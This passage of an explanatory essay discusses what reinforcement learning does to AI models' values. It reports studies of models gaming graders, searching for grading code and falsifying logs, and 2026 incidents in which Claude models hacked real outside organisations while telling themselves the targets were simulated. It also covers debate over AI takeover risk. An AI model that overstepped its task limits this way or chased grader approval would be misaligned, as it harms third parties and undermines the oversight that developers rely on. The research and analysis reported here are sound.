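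Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports, and in harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. The late snapshot sided more with the grader when the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. When two of these other authorities disagreed, training made comparatively little difference to which one the model followed, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. The team also tested a smaller OpenAI model that others had trained until it cheated on its coding tests. On one style feature, this model shifted towards the grader's side by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

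This is the closest thing so far to a direct test, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The earliest snapshot had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show what the model was like beforehand. The team had to rewrite their documents many times before the models reliably acted on them. The method also can't be used to determine whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Keys and Chests raised the same problem, since an agent that wants keys and one that wants what keys open may behave identically.

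Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same run in a March 2026 post for OpenAI. They found that the model's reasoning before it acted focused increasingly on how its work would be scored or monitored. Sometimes it searched for the grading program. Its misconduct didn't increase in the same way. In one test of power-seeking, the model misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the beginning. They also looked for the malicious persona found in the emergent misalignment studies and saw no sign of it. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this model focus more on its score without making it hostile.

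Safety training later reduced one kind of misconduct, falsifying logs, from 95% of attempts to under 1%. In the same test, the model also almost stopped writing down reasoning about oversight. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had only stopped writing down the old ones.

Results for another model are more mixed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, through training on tasks with checkable answers. It measured how often the model showed behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, such as protecting itself, acquiring resources or resisting oversight. After learning from examples, the model showed such behaviour in 25.0% of cases. The rate rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning but fell to 11.8% by the end. A larger version also finished with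 a lower rate than it started with. The AI judges that scored the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The fall is welcome, but it is weak evidence about the goals the model had acquired. A model trained on problems with definite answers may just get better at sticking to the question. Few such problems reward acquiring resources, so the model has little chance to learn to do it. Neither study found that reinforcement learning on tasks made a model care more about people for their own sake, but neither was designed to test for this.

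### Values that were there from the start

Much of what a model appears to value comes from earlier training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a small language model's positions on subjects such as abortion and found that they formed while it learned to imitate example conversations. They hardly changed when the researchers then trained it on people's preferences between answers, using three common methods and two popular datasets. This later stage was not the kind of reinforcement learning that o3 had, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model's values came from its most recent training.

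Goertzel had also predicted that an AI with human values would keep changing them as it improved itself, much as people would if they could upgrade their own minds. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a small version of this self-improvement. In 54 runs, six models repeatedly revised their own prompts, sometimes more than a hundred times. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs, and no model developed values that favoured deception or harm. When the models were completely free to choose their aims, they all settled on values that most people would approve of.

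These values were already in the first prompt each model wrote, so the revisions preserved them rather than created them. A model that has learned to describe itself as an honest, curious assistant will probably do so again when asked to improve that description. The experiment gives some reassurance that models don't quickly abandon their stated values when revising their prompts. It can't show whether they would keep those values if doing so made a task harder.

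### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

During some real tasks, the conflict was severe. In July, just over a week after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape from a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment of the models' behaviour. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

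The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious software package that its target would install. It needed an account to do that, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Nobody had given the model a goal of getting money or a phone number. It pursued them because they were steps towards publishing the package.

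Anthropic at first accepted the explanation that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because the models kept writing this, but it no longer does. When its researchers showed pieces of the evidence one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that possibility, but it continued about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

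Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. Behaviour varied between models. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had none.

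It is hard to infer a final value from any of this. Mythos 5 might have wanted to complete the task for its own sake, or wanted whatever score it expected for completing it. An experiment with reminders suggests that both explanations are too simple. When the researchers told the model to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. An agent that cared only about the secret information would have ignored the reminder from the start, unless it feared the consequences. An agent that firmly cared about outsiders would hardly have needed a reminder, and would not have stopped caring after three steps. Mythos 5 gave the limits on its task some weight, but it seems to have given them less as it became absorbed in the work.

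The lack of other goals in these records is mildly reassuring, but the exercises gave the models few occasions to show any. An agent with a different goal could also have worked hard at the task as a means to that goal. The incidents do show that a model can call an attack on a real software repository "not okay", as Mythos 5 did early on, and then carry it out after persuading itself that the repository wasn't real. There is something very human about that, but a model that learned to reason from human writing may also have learned how people make excuses.

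### How much does good conduct count for?

In a 2025 essay, shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the case for thinking of AIs as alien minds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high reward. In Carlsmith's account of their argument, these drives lead to good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe if the AI were much more powerful or in circumstances very unlike training.

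Carlsmith doubts that the drives have to be so strange. Unlike our ancestors, who had no concept of genetic fitness, language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean very early, before developers shape their conduct. A model that understands these concepts need not act on them, as Carlsmith agrees, but it is more likely to end up with them among its goals. Fairly simple training has also produced good conduct that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people who treat every bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard often refuse to learn anything from the good cases.

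AI models' bad conduct so far has mostly served aims that people can recognise. When models have deceived someone or resisted being shut down, they have usually been trying to finish a task, be helpful, prevent some harm, or play a character. Carlsmith allows that some may have come to want survival or power for its own sake after first pursuing it as a means. When he wrote his essay, he had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something truly bizarre. The incidents of 2026 came later, but they also involved a recognisable aim, since the models were trying to finish the exercise.

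Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that good conduct in training is weak evidence of good values because many different motives would produce it. How weak depends on the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with good values behaves well in 99% of ordinary tests, and one that only wants to please its grader does so in 98%. Passing 100 such tests in a row would make good values only about 2.8 times as likely, relative to grader-pleasing, as they were before. Now suppose we could test both models in situations where they believed nobody would ever check, and the first still behaved well 99% of the time but the grader-pleaser only half the time. Passing ten of those tests in a row would make good values more than 900 times as likely, relative to grader-pleasing, as they were before.

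Tests of the second kind are difficult to build because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of describing the grader in the instructions. Their results support Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, since the late o3 snapshot kept its promises mainly when it believed that doing so would score well. But that snapshot had not yet had safety training, so its behaviour isn't representative of released models. Carlsmith's point about good cases also still stands, because continuing to behave well in unfamiliar situations is a harder test than behaving well in familiar ones.

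Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be strange if we understood them properly. He is less alarmed by this than Yudkowsky and Soares, because he thinks an AI's motives can be safe without being very human. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI might have reasons that seem odd to us for following instructions and refusing to deceive people or seize power. Its values would have to be almost exactly right only if it were going to reshape the whole future according to them, and Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build an AI for that purpose.

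This lowers the standard that an AI's values have to meet, but it relies heavily on the AI's refusals. As Carlsmith acknowledges, an AI that won't break a rule may still find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't cover, and the stranger its motives are, the harder it is for people to predict such plans. Mythos 5 had a version of the right refusal, since it wrote that attacking the real repository would be wrong, but it then decided that the repository it was attacking was a fake. Carlsmith thinks that relying on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from taking control "seems extremely dangerous", and that if people have to do it, they should stop as soon as they can.
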